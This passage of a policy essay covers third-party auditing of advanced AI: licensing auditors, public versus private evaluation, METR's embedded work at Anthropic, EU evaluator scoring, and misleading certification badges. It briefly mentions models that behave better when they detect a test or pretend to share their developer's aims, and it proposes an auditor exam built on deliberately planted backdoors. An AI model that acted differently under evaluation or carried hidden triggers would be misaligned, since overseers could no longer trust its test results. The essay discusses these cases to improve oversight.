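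A licence also makes compulsory access easier to justify. An auditor who sees unredacted safety tests may learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and one who works on the developer's systems could become a target for spies. A government that forces a company to admit an auditor should first check that the auditor can keep secrets. Registration might identify auditors without checking whether they can do so.

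Fathom, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, sees licensing as a way to keep up with technology, because the law sets the goal and competing auditors improve their methods for reaching it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could produce better tests than a method written into law, but developers choose their own auditors and may prefer a lenient one to an inventive one. Because of the protection from lawsuits, an IVO would be accountable for outcomes almost entirely through its licence.

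### Why a licence might fail

An IVO needs people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies that build them or did until recently. A strict independence rule would exclude many of these people and could cause a shortage of auditors like the one Europe's medical device makers faced after 2021. A loose rule would fill IVOs with the developers' former colleagues.

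A shortage of IVOs also makes the threat of revocation less credible. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $10 million a year (these figures are also invented). If a strict report carries a 30% chance of losing one client for three years, its expected cost to the IVO is $9 million. Losing its licence for three years would cost the IVO $60 million, so leniency pays if the chance of that is below 15%. Suppose also that the country has only three IVOs, and officials would revoke the licence in only half of the cases they uncovered because they couldn't find a replacement. Leniency would then pay if the chance of discovery was below 30%.

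Licensed firms might also use the rules against their competitors by lobbying for tests that only they know how to run, or for so much paperwork that a university group would never apply. The FRONTIER Act directs the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on barriers to entry and on how independent the IVOs are. These reports could expose capture, but Congress would still have to act on them.

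A licence based on an approved plan could also slow improvements to auditing methods. If Calder discovers that models behave better when they detect its standard test, it should change the test at once, but a cautious lawyer might advise it to wait for official approval. The bills reduce this danger by requiring a procedure for updating methods and by punishing only departures from the plan that seriously impair the auditor's work. Officials could reduce it further by approving the kind of evidence an auditor must produce without specifying the exact test.

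The hardest objection to answer is that licensing could give politicians control over auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes licences. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could license its preferred auditor, or threaten one that had written an embarrassing report. It could also weaken the system by licensing nobody. Expert panels may advise on licences, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to follow them, and the licensing provisions include no special appeal for an auditor that loses its licence. The auditor could probably sue under general administrative law, but its clients might leave long before the court ruled.

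Europe's medical device rules protect better against this, because a government must justify any decision to ignore outside advice on a notified body. Congress could make the expert panels' opinions public and likewise require the Under Secretary to give written reasons for any decision that departs from them.

### Should public bodies do the most sensitive audits?

Licensing assumes that a private firm should do the audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) questioned this by comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and on what the auditor has to examine.

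For advanced AI, they considered how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a developer's claims. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, and run tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers.

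Case studies can't prove that the same division would work for AI. The researchers chose the features they considered important, and none of the other industries' products changes as quickly as AI. But their reasoning fits the hardest parts of the American bills. To test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, an evaluator may need secret information about how such weapons work. A government already employs people cleared to know it, but would have to share it with every private IVO that ran the test.

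It also suits the judgement about what risk is "acceptable". Deciding whether $40 billion in benefits justifies a small chance of a pandemic isn't a technical finding. Voters can at least hold a minister or a president responsible for that decision, but they can't remove the partner who signs an IVO's report. EU legislators reached a similar conclusion about biometric systems for the police and barred commercial certifiers from assessing them.

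Public auditors would not depend on developers for their next contract, which removes the incentive behind Calder's 9%. They could still go easy on a company they hoped would hire them later, or one their government regarded as a national champion. Public auditing is also more vulnerable to political control than licensing, because a government can reassign an employee who wrote an unwelcome report, whereas a private auditor may resist its pressure.

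Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for about 330 people but leave nothing for computing or the Center's many other tasks. The draft also removes a limit of 15 on certain expert appointments and lets the Center pay well above normal government rates, though it might still struggle to match what the developers offer.

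Public auditing therefore looks most practical for a short list of tests, such as those for biological weapons and for models that can escape control. Private auditors could check whether each developer follows its own safety framework, which the FRONTIER Act already allows them to do without a licence. A licence would be most useful for auditors who judge a developer's other safeguards.

Public staff could also repeat a random sample of the licensed auditors' tests. Both bills let officials order a new audit to check earlier findings, but the developer would again hire the firm that does it. In Gujarat, the engineers who re-checked the auditors' readings worked for neither the factory nor the auditor.

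## How can evaluators show they are qualified where no accreditation exists?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on the most advanced models. Each company controls risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and an internal team checks the controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees the process. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

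The signatories didn't define who is qualified to be the outside assessor. As Desai points out, they also didn't say what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep the promise by giving biologists and security researchers six months inside the company, and another by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she gains if developers need formally qualified assessors. Her criticism still holds, because anyone can check it against a two-page text. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. A newcomer can easily disclose its conflicts, but requiring qualifications and independent review would favor established firms like hers, which already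 have the qualifications and the reviewers.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed with the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so they may pick auditors before deciding what the auditors will check, which would make it hard to know what expertise to look for.

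Suppose Hollin, an invented laboratory in Bristol with eight biologists, wants some of this work. Its staff have studied dangerous viruses for years and can judge whether a model's advice would help an attacker, but none of them has ever audited anything. Calder's auditors know how to collect evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but they couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a harmless wrong one.

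### How developers choose their assessors

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

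*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under his plan, embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise and independence. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. To be independent, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, which suggests that it doesn't expect evaluators to come from any single profession.

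A ban on financial dependence does not specify how much a developer may pay an evaluator. If Hollin earns £800,000 a year, including £400,000 from one developer, that client provides half of its income. The same contract would be a negligible share of Accenture's income. A fair test of financial independence has to include the client's share of the evaluator's income, and small specialists will find it harder to pass than large firms that know less about the subject.

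### Publishing a conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

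Anthropic had a legitimate reason for the redactions, because competitors could learn from a report how to train models faster, which could increase the danger the report was meant to measure. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, which is much better than redaction without disclosure. METR listed the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard even to describe.

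But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Readers of such a report can't repeat the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement, so they have more reason to ask how good that judgement is.

Redactions don't always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might pursue goals of their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marked. The subject may explain the difference, because research methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

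Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

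Gyges wrote in September, before METR's team had started work. The publication terms address part of his criticism, since a company can't easily suppress a bad report it has no power to veto. They don't address his point about revocation. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The social ties are harder to judge. METR disclosed them, to its credit, and few people outside that circle understand these models well. Still, disclosure only warns readers of a possible bias without removing it.

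### A record anyone can check

An evaluator without a certificate can point to its past work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with models automating research. It later updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and published both versions with an appendix on how they differed. Outsiders can see which opinions changed after discussions with the company and ask whether METR corrected a mistake or gave in to the company.

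Hollin has no such record and can't easily build one, because it needs access to models to prove itself, and developers give access to evaluators who have already done so. It could start by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and publishing its questions (except the hazardous ones), scoring rules and error rate. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about working together on evaluation, so Solaiman isn't disinterested either.

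A practical exam with planted faults would be fairer to newcomers. An organiser might train a model to drop its safeguards when a user writes in Portuguese or claims to be a vet, then count how many of these faults each applicant finds.

The organiser would need to plant enough faults to tell skilled testers from weak ones. Suppose the faults are equally hard to spot, and a skilled tester finds 80% of them on average while a weak one finds half. With ten faults and a pass mark of seven, the skilled tester passes 88% of the time and the weak one 17%. With twenty faults and a pass mark of fourteen, they pass 91% and 6% of the time. The organiser should also deduct marks for false alarms, or applicants could pass by reporting everything.

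Such an exam measures how well a laboratory finds the kinds of fault the organiser thought of. It can't show whether Hollin would stand up to a developer that disputed a finding. But it would take the laboratory a few weeks of work instead of years, and markers could grade the results without knowing its name.

### The EU's plan to score evaluators

The EU has gone further than the White House toward defining a qualified evaluator. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, those most capable of large-scale harm, to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice adds detail, including on the use of external evaluators. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these developers, is designing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

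According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should understand the risk in question, be skilled in evaluating models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The requirement for risk knowledge helps Hollin because it treats biology as a qualification in its own right.

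The AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had picked 20 organisations for their experience evaluating models and the quality of their "thought leadership" in AI governance, and experts from 19 took part. The experts suggested clarifications to the scoring and criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published a report in October but said its views could change.

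It made sense to consult the people who know most about evaluation, but they stand to benefit from criteria that match their own qualifications. A laboratory that studies viruses and publishes little about policy would probably not have earned a place at the workshop, so somebody should check that the final system doesn't treat policy papers as evidence of technical skill.

Much will depend on how the Office combines the scores. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it marks evaluators out of ten on three criteria.

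| Evaluator | Knowledge of biology | Skill in evaluation | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollin | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| A large consultancy | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| The two working together | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.3 |

Hollin would beat the consultancy if the Office looked only at averages, but would fail if the Office required at least five on every criterion, while the consultancy would pass. Neither rule works well alone, because an average lets independence make up for incompetence, and a minimum on every criterion excludes the best biologists for lacking a skill that a colleague could supply.

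Scoring the team as a whole would solve most of this problem. A team can rely on whichever member knows the most about viruses, so the last row shows the higher score for each skill. For independence, the team gets the lower score, because the other members can't make up for one who depends on the developer for income.

### Certify the person, the method or the firm?

Britain has approached the problem as one of building a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent providers made up a relatively small part of that market. The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed barriers to adopting AI. The forecast is better evidence of the government's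 hopes than of the quality of audits, and the government that made it left office in 2026.

The roadmap assessed three ways to raise quality, each of which would affect Hollin differently: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms.

Certifying people is probably the quickest option to start, since an examining body can already follow ISO/IEC 17024. A biologist at Hollin could study for the exam in the evenings. But if the exam mainly covered AI law and risk management, Calder's auditors would pass it more easily than she would, and a developer that relied on the results would hire the wrong people to test for biological risk.

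Certifying a method suits Hollin better. An outsider could check whether its test has clear instructions, gives similar results when repeated and separates useful advice from nonsense. But the test could become obsolete within months, and the laboratory might keep using an old version because it was certified.

A developer would learn the most from accreditation of the whole firm, because assessors would examine Hollin's staff, methods and conflicts of interest together. This is also the hardest option to introduce, because accreditation bodies assess applicants against a settled standard, and specialists still disagree about how to measure whether a model gives an attacker meaningful help.

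Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, asked 15 people who worked on audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training what they thought of such schemes. The researchers were from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy & Technology in the United States. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should issue the credentials.

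Fifteen interviews can show that practitioners haven't settled these questions, but not whether certified auditors find more faults. The interviewees doubted that certification would solve everything, and some complained that standards constrain their work. That complaint is a concern for anyone who plans to write a standard for biological testing, because an evaluator who must run a fixed list of questions has less time to follow up a strange answer.

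Groves and colleagues recommend separating the skills every assessor needs from those only specialists need, and building certification from modular tracks. Hollin's biologists, for example, might take a short common module and a demanding one in biological risk, and skip those on hiring or credit scoring. This is a better design than a single exam, provided the certificate names the tracks its holder has passed. Otherwise someone who had passed only the hiring module could present the certificate to a developer that needed a virologist.

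They also recommend building a professional culture with shared ethical norms. These norms could matter more than an exam when a client asks for a less critical report. An evaluator who expects colleagues to shun anyone who gives in has a reason to refuse, even if nobody else will ever see the evidence.

The term "third party" can mislead buyers because its definitions differ. Groves and colleagues reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company, and call contracted assessors "second parties". ISO/IEC would class Hollin as a third party as long as it had no stake in the model and no interest as a user. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise an assessment as third-party under one definition even though it wouldn't qualify under the other.

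### A proposed accreditation programme

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed plan for filling this gap. It proposes a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with tiered certifications, endorsements for particular specialities and ways to hold auditors to account. Unlike the licences that Congress is considering, this programme would come from the evaluation field.

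Hollin needs a specialist endorsement, which would let the laboratory prove that it can test for biological risk without also proving that it can audit a data centre's security or a board's decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole company, because harm can come from poor security or from a model the company never releases. But they accept that one audit may cover one area, as long as other audits cover the rest.

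They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI in general.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
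- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

These levels describe audits, but a programme could also use them to qualify auditors. A small laboratory might qualify for level 1 work on its own and need partners for level 2, which requires interviews with staff and access to internal records. Developers would then know what they were buying. PIP's auditors did something like level 1 work, relying on documents the company chose to show them, yet patients took the CE mark as proof that someone had ruled out fraud.

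To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, which would address the financial incentive Calder had to be lenient.

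Almost fifty people contributed to the paper, and only the lead author necessarily endorses all of it. Several contributors work for organisations that might apply for accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is hard to avoid when so few people do this work, but a programme run by its own future members could set entry requirements that keep newcomers out, or set them so low that every founding member passes.

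The paper proposes a separate non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. A government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public research on the quality of audits. The exam with planted faults would be a good first project, because its results would be a better basis for the programme's tiers than reputation.

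Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a rule that would protect auditing and safety research done in good faith from legal action, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They add that the rule must not create a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for harm.

Hollin has good reason to want this protection, because a single lawsuit could close the laboratory, whereas a large consultancy has lawyers and insurance. The conditional safe harbour is also stricter than the protection in the American licensing bills, because a careless auditor would lose it and could be sued over a bad report. Under those bills, a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct.

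The condition relies on best practices, but biological testing has few that everyone accepts. A cautious laboratory might stay away because it couldn't tell whether a court would later approve of its methods. Legislators could reduce that risk by naming specific acts, such as writing the test plan in advance, keeping complete logs, storing hazardous results securely and telling the developer promptly about serious findings. Hollin could show it had done each of these without waiting for the field to agree on the best test.

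### A laboratory that can't audit and an auditor that can't do biology

Auditing is quicker to learn than virology. Hollin's biologists could probably complete the audit training and supervised audits that ISO/IEC 42006 requires within a few months, while Calder's auditors would need years to learn enough virology to challenge a developer's claim that its model's answers are harmless. A scheme that required an audit qualification first would therefore turn away the biologists, who are scarcer, because they lacked training they could soon complete.

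The training still matters. A scientist used to open-ended research might change the scoring after seeing the first results, or forget to record which version of the model she tested. She might also accept a developer's choice of questions because it seemed reasonable. Any of these mistakes could ruin an audit, even if she knew her subject well.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia when no single one has all the skills needed. Hollin and Calder could divide the work according to what each can show it does well. Hollin could design and run the biological tests, and Calder could check for conflicts of interest, keep the evidence in order and examine whether staff followed the developer's safety procedures. They would also need a machine learning specialist, since neither firm knows how a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being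 tested.

Security is expensive for a small laboratory, but it may be able to rely on the developer's. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an arrangement in which only some members of the audit team see certain information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's staff already work at Anthropic on Anthropic's equipment. However, a developer may be able to see what evaluators type into its machines. If Hollin used its best questions there, it would have to assume that the developer knew them and write new ones for the next audit.

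The partnership could fail if the two firms disagree. Suppose Hollin gives harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones to two groups of 40 volunteers without biological training. In the group that uses the model, 14 succeed. In the group that has only a search engine, 5 succeed. Hollin considers this a serious warning. Calder, which signed the contract and hopes to renew it, wants to call it a "minor observation" because the developer has a written procedure for such cases.

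If Calder alone controls the report, it can ignore the biologists' expertise. EU medical device law requires the final report on a certifier to record any disagreement between the visiting experts and the national authority. A contract could similarly require the report to include the specialist's findings, in the specialist's own words and under its name, and let Hollin tell the developer's board if Calder left them out.

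## How can a private framework be kept from passing as official approval?

Few of a developer's customers would read Hollin and Calder's report. Most would see only a line on the developer's website, such as "independently certified for biological safety", and some would assume that a government had approved the certifiers. Anyone may write a private framework and award badges under it, and some frameworks test AI systems more strictly than the law requires. The difficulty is preserving that freedom while preventing customers from mistaking a badge for official approval.

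### Five claims a buyer might see

Suppose the vendor that wants to sell ranking software to the hospital group makes these claims on its website. (FairRank is an invented badge.)

| Claim | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| "Approved under the EU AI Act" | Nothing. Vendors assess hiring software themselves, and no authority approves it. |
| "Aligned with the EU AI Act" | An employee compared the company's policies with a summary of the Act. |
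| "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | A genuine certificate, but only for the team that runs the company's chatbot. |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with an accreditation body's symbol | The certifier has accreditation, but only for certifying information security. |
| "FairRank badge, criteria version 3, awarded after tests of release 4.2 in May 2026. Not an assessment under the AI Act." | Exactly what the vendor claims. |

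A regulator could disprove the claim of approval in minutes. The claim "aligned with" is much harder to challenge because the phrase has no agreed meaning and the employee did compare the policies with something. The chatbot team's certificate and the accreditation symbol are genuine, so they will satisfy a buyer who checks only that they exist. The FairRank tests may be poor, but the vendor has at least told the hospital what to ask for.

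### The mask certificates of 2020

Under EU law, a notified body must normally check respirator masks before they go on sale. In March 2020, Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital received 3,000 of them in boxes with the CE mark, backed by papers from an established certifier. The director had no doubts about the masks, but nobody had tested them to European standards, according to OCCRP's *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020), an investigation by a network of journalists and 16 media partners.

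The exporter used certificates from Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM), an Italian firm. ECM was a notified body for radio equipment and certain medical devices, but not for protective equipment. The reporters verified at least 66 certificates it had issued for protective equipment that year.

Ente Certificazione Macchine's *Certificate of Compliance* (2020) shows how such a paper could mislead, although this copy may be one of the forgeries that also circulated. It cites the European standard for respirators and the EU regulation on protective equipment, and bears a stamp reading "European Conformity Type Approved". According to a remark below, ECM issued the document voluntarily and found the manufacturer's paperwork satisfactory for ECM's own mark. The manufacturer remains responsible for CE marking and must go to a notified body "if necessary". A careful reader could work out that the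 paper had no legal force, but a hospital manager buying respirators for the first time during a pandemic probably wouldn't.

Sellers then claimed more for the certificates than ECM had. ECM called them voluntary, but a Lithuanian importer called them "pre-certificates", and a supplier emailed a Swedish town "the CE certificate you requested". Some masks carried the CE mark with ECM's four-digit number, and ECM said others had used the number improperly.

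In at least ten cases, products with ECM certificates later failed minimum tests or prompted safety alerts. These cases don't give a failure rate, because the reporters were looking for suspicious orders. In independent Swedish tests, masks with fake or questionable papers failed more than half the time, but some manufacturers had apparently bought useless papers for masks that would have passed a proper assessment. Buyers couldn't judge a certificate by its price either, since ECM asked for €20,000 in one draft contract, about what an authorised body would charge for a real assessment with testing.

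ECM's chief executive replied that its Chinese customers knew they needed a notified body for CE marking, and that the company wasn't responsible for improper use of its documents. Even if ECM warned every customer, the warning never reached the people at risk, who were hospital staff several sales later. A disclaimer protects them only if it stays with the claim and is as easy to see as the claim itself.

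### Who noticed, and what the authorities did

Trade associations did much of the early work of identifying suspicious certificates. The European Safety Federation, which represents suppliers of protective equipment, kept a running list, *Suspicious certificates for PPE* (2020). Its British counterpart, BSIF, was answering more than 40 requests a day to authenticate certificates, according to its *Bogus and suspicious certificates for PPE for COVID-19*. In Italy, ANCE's *Mascherine in edilizia* (2020) directed builders to a web page where the national accreditation body, Accredia, showed six examples of documents that were not certificates of conformity.

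The key check was whether the issuer was a notified body for protective equipment. Checking whether the certificate was authentic was less useful, since even a genuine ECM certificate had no legal value. ICR Polska, a Polish certifier that had issued similar documents, ran an online checker that didn't distinguish between certificates the company had cancelled and forgeries in its name.

On 7 April 2020, Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, asked every certifier it accredited to stop issuing voluntary attestations for products that needed a notified body (*Circolare Informativa DC N.07/2020*, 2020). It warned that the attestations' references to EU laws, harmonised standards and the CE logo made recipients think they held a valid certificate. It promised to check compliance at its next visits and reminded certifiers that it could reduce or revoke their accreditation. But it admitted that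 it didn't know whether accredited certifiers were allowed to issue these attestations, and said it had asked the European Commission.

ECM's €20,000 offer came nearly three weeks after that circular. On 7 May, Accredia announced in *Provvedimenti sanzionatori* (2020) that ECM was barred for six months from extending its accreditation and would face closer surveillance, possibly with unannounced visits. Accredia classed these sanctions as minor and didn't publish its reasons. ICR Polska had already withdrawn every certificate it issued between 1 and 26 March.

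The EU's anti-fraud office began coordinating action against fake pandemic products on 19 March, according to OLAF (2020). Eucrim's *OLAF Investigation into Fake COVID-19 Related Products* reports that the office had identified more than 340 suspect companies by mid-May. The number of suspect companies later reached 1,000, with more than 14 million items seized, according to Agence Europe's *OLAF investigates smuggling of Covid-19 vaccines*. These totals include forged papers and products such as disinfectants, so they don't measure the trade in voluntary certificates.

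Guidance for inexperienced buyers took longer. The Commission's advice on checking masks and medical devices, reproduced in Certifico's *Faq COVID-19* (2020), is dated 25 May, two months after the Lithuanian delivery. The Commission gave its view of the certificates in *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022), a note to national authorities that came 29 months after Accredia's circular. By then the practice had spread to fireworks and civil explosives. ProductIP's *Unregulated certificates* (2025) reports that the Commission repeated its warning in August 2025, but only in its news on radio equipment.

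### Protected marks and protected words

EU law allows the CE mark only on products for which a specific law requires it, and bans signs that could mislead people about what the mark means. The European Commission concludes that a voluntary certificate may not carry the mark. A notified body may use its number only for the laws under which it is notified, and must label its other work "non-notified". If a body misuses its status, its national authority should consider withdrawing the notification.

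The Commission also wants to limit the word "certificate". Where a product law requires no outside assessment and a manufacturer pays for one anyway, the Commission accepts the word only if the assessor is a notified body for that area. Applied literally to the AI Act, this would mean nobody could issue a "certificate" for CV-screening software, because no certifier can currently become a notified body for it. The Commission's note is older than the Act and isn't binding law. It also concerns products, so it probably doesn't affect certificates for management systems. A cautious certifier could call its document an assessment report instead, losing only some marketing value.

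"Accredited" has similar protection in Europe. The European Commission's *'Non-national accreditation bodies' that claim to provide accreditation* (2014) takes the view that private rivals of the national accreditation bodies must use another word for what they do. It notes that some public authorities had already accepted such rivals' approvals as authoritative. The paper leaves the final decision to the EU's Court of Justice. American firms are free to use the term more loosely, as with "accredited" auditors for AIUC-1, so a European hospital that reads an American vendor's website will encounter both meanings.

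An accreditation body can suspend a certifier that misuses its symbol, but it must rely on trade mark law or the courts to act against a firm it never accredited. None of these rules stops a vendor from writing "aligned with the EU AI Act" in plain text, with no CE mark, notified body number or accreditation symbol.

### Trade marks and advertising law

FairRank's owner could register its badge as an EU certification mark, a kind of trade mark that other companies may use if their products meet stated conditions. The owner must file the conditions and may not sell the kind of product it certifies. It can lose the mark if it fails to take reasonable steps against misuse or if the mark comes to mislead the public.

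Registering the badge as a trade mark would let its owner sue a vendor that displayed it after failing the test. But an owner that depends on vendors' fees may not want to sue them, and the trade mark office doesn't check whether the tests find biased software. A published rulebook also proves little by itself, since the certificate in ECM's name refers to one.

Consumer law reaches further, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices in all circumstances. A company may not display a trust mark without authorisation, or falsely claim that a public or private body has approved its product or that a code of conduct has official endorsement. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that authorities don't have to show that a blacklisted claim changed anyone's decision. Advertising a phone app as "approved under the AI Act" when no one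 had approved it would therefore break the law as soon as the advertisement appeared.

The Directive protects only consumers, though, and most buyers of high-risk AI are businesses or public bodies. EU countries may extend the protection to businesses. Where they haven't, the hospital group would have to rely on a weaker directive on misleading advertising, under which it matters whether the claim is likely to affect buyers' behaviour. Even for a consumer app, an authority would have to argue that "aligned with" misleads the average person, because the phrase isn't on the blacklist.

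### A ban on empty labels

Since 27 September 2026, the blacklist has also banned sustainability labels that neither come from a public authority nor rest on a certification scheme. The scheme must meet conditions that would be useful for AI badges too:

- Its requirements are public, and its owner has consulted experts and stakeholders on them.
- Any company willing and able to comply can join on fair terms.
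- A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, monitors compliance.

The European Commission adds that a scheme's owner and its monitor must be separate legal entities, even though some international standards might let one organisation do both jobs. The company that displays the label may own the scheme, as long as its competitors can join and an outsider does the monitoring. Labels already on the market got no extra time to comply.

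Some AI badges may already fall under this ban. A sustainability label can refer to a product's "social characteristics", which include equal treatment and ethical commitments. A dating app that shows consumers a badge for "fair and ethical AI" could therefore need a proper certification scheme behind it. The wording seems broad enough to cover such a badge, but the Commission hasn't applied the rule to AI in this way, and its answers don't bind the courts.

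Legislators could extend the same conditions to every AI badge companies display, including those aimed at business customers. That would remove badges that vendors award themselves or buy with a questionnaire and a fee. It would not make the remaining badges strict, because each badge's owner would still decide what to require, and the company could still choose and pay the firm that checks it.

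### The TRUSTe case

American law relies less on lists of banned claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In November 2014 it used this power against TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites.

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed check, and to stop misrepresenting its work.

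The case matters for AI because TRUSTe had authorised companies to display its seals, but deceived people about its own checks. If FairRank's owner advertised quarterly tests and ran them once a year, the FTC could bring a similar case. But if the owner had promised only a single test, it could leave the badge on a model that had changed completely without breaking any promise to retest. The FTC would then have to show that the badge itself misled buyers.

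TRUSTe also ran a children's privacy programme that the FTC had formally approved, but that approval did not guarantee that the company did its other work properly. Sridhar, writing in 2023 for BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs its own privacy schemes, argued that certification schemes should be able to refer rule-breaking members to the FTC. TRUSTe's missed checks are a reason to let outsiders report the scheme's owner as well.

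### How to check a claim

Public registers solve part of the problem, if buyers know what to look for. NANDO, the European Commission's database of notified bodies, lists each body's number, the laws under which it is notified and the products it may assess. A buyer who looked up ECM's number and read only the name would have felt reassured, but the list of laws showed that ECM was not notified for protective equipment.

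A certifier's own database can expose a forged certificate, but it can't show whether the certifier had the authority to issue a genuine one. In its *Warning* about forged mask certificates, BSI told buyers to look up the company and certificate number in its directory. For management systems, the accreditation forum IAF set up CertSearch, a worldwide database of accredited certificates. A missing entry is a reason to ask the accreditation body about the certificate, but it doesn't prove fraud.

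People may also mistake registration in the AI Act's own database of high-risk systems for official approval. Providers enter most of the information themselves, so "registered in the EU database" will mean only that a provider filled in a form. Some providers will probably advertise it as if an official had examined the product.

A buyer can check most claims in six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim and who issued it. If nobody but the vendor stands behind it, treat it as advertising.
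2. Find out whether a law requires an outside assessment. If it does, look up the assessor in NANDO and check that it is notified for that law and that type of product.
3. If the certificate carries an accreditation symbol, check the certifier's scope on the accreditation body's website, including the exact standard.
4. Ask the issuer whether the certificate is genuine and still valid. Use contact details from the register, because a forger can print a false telephone number.
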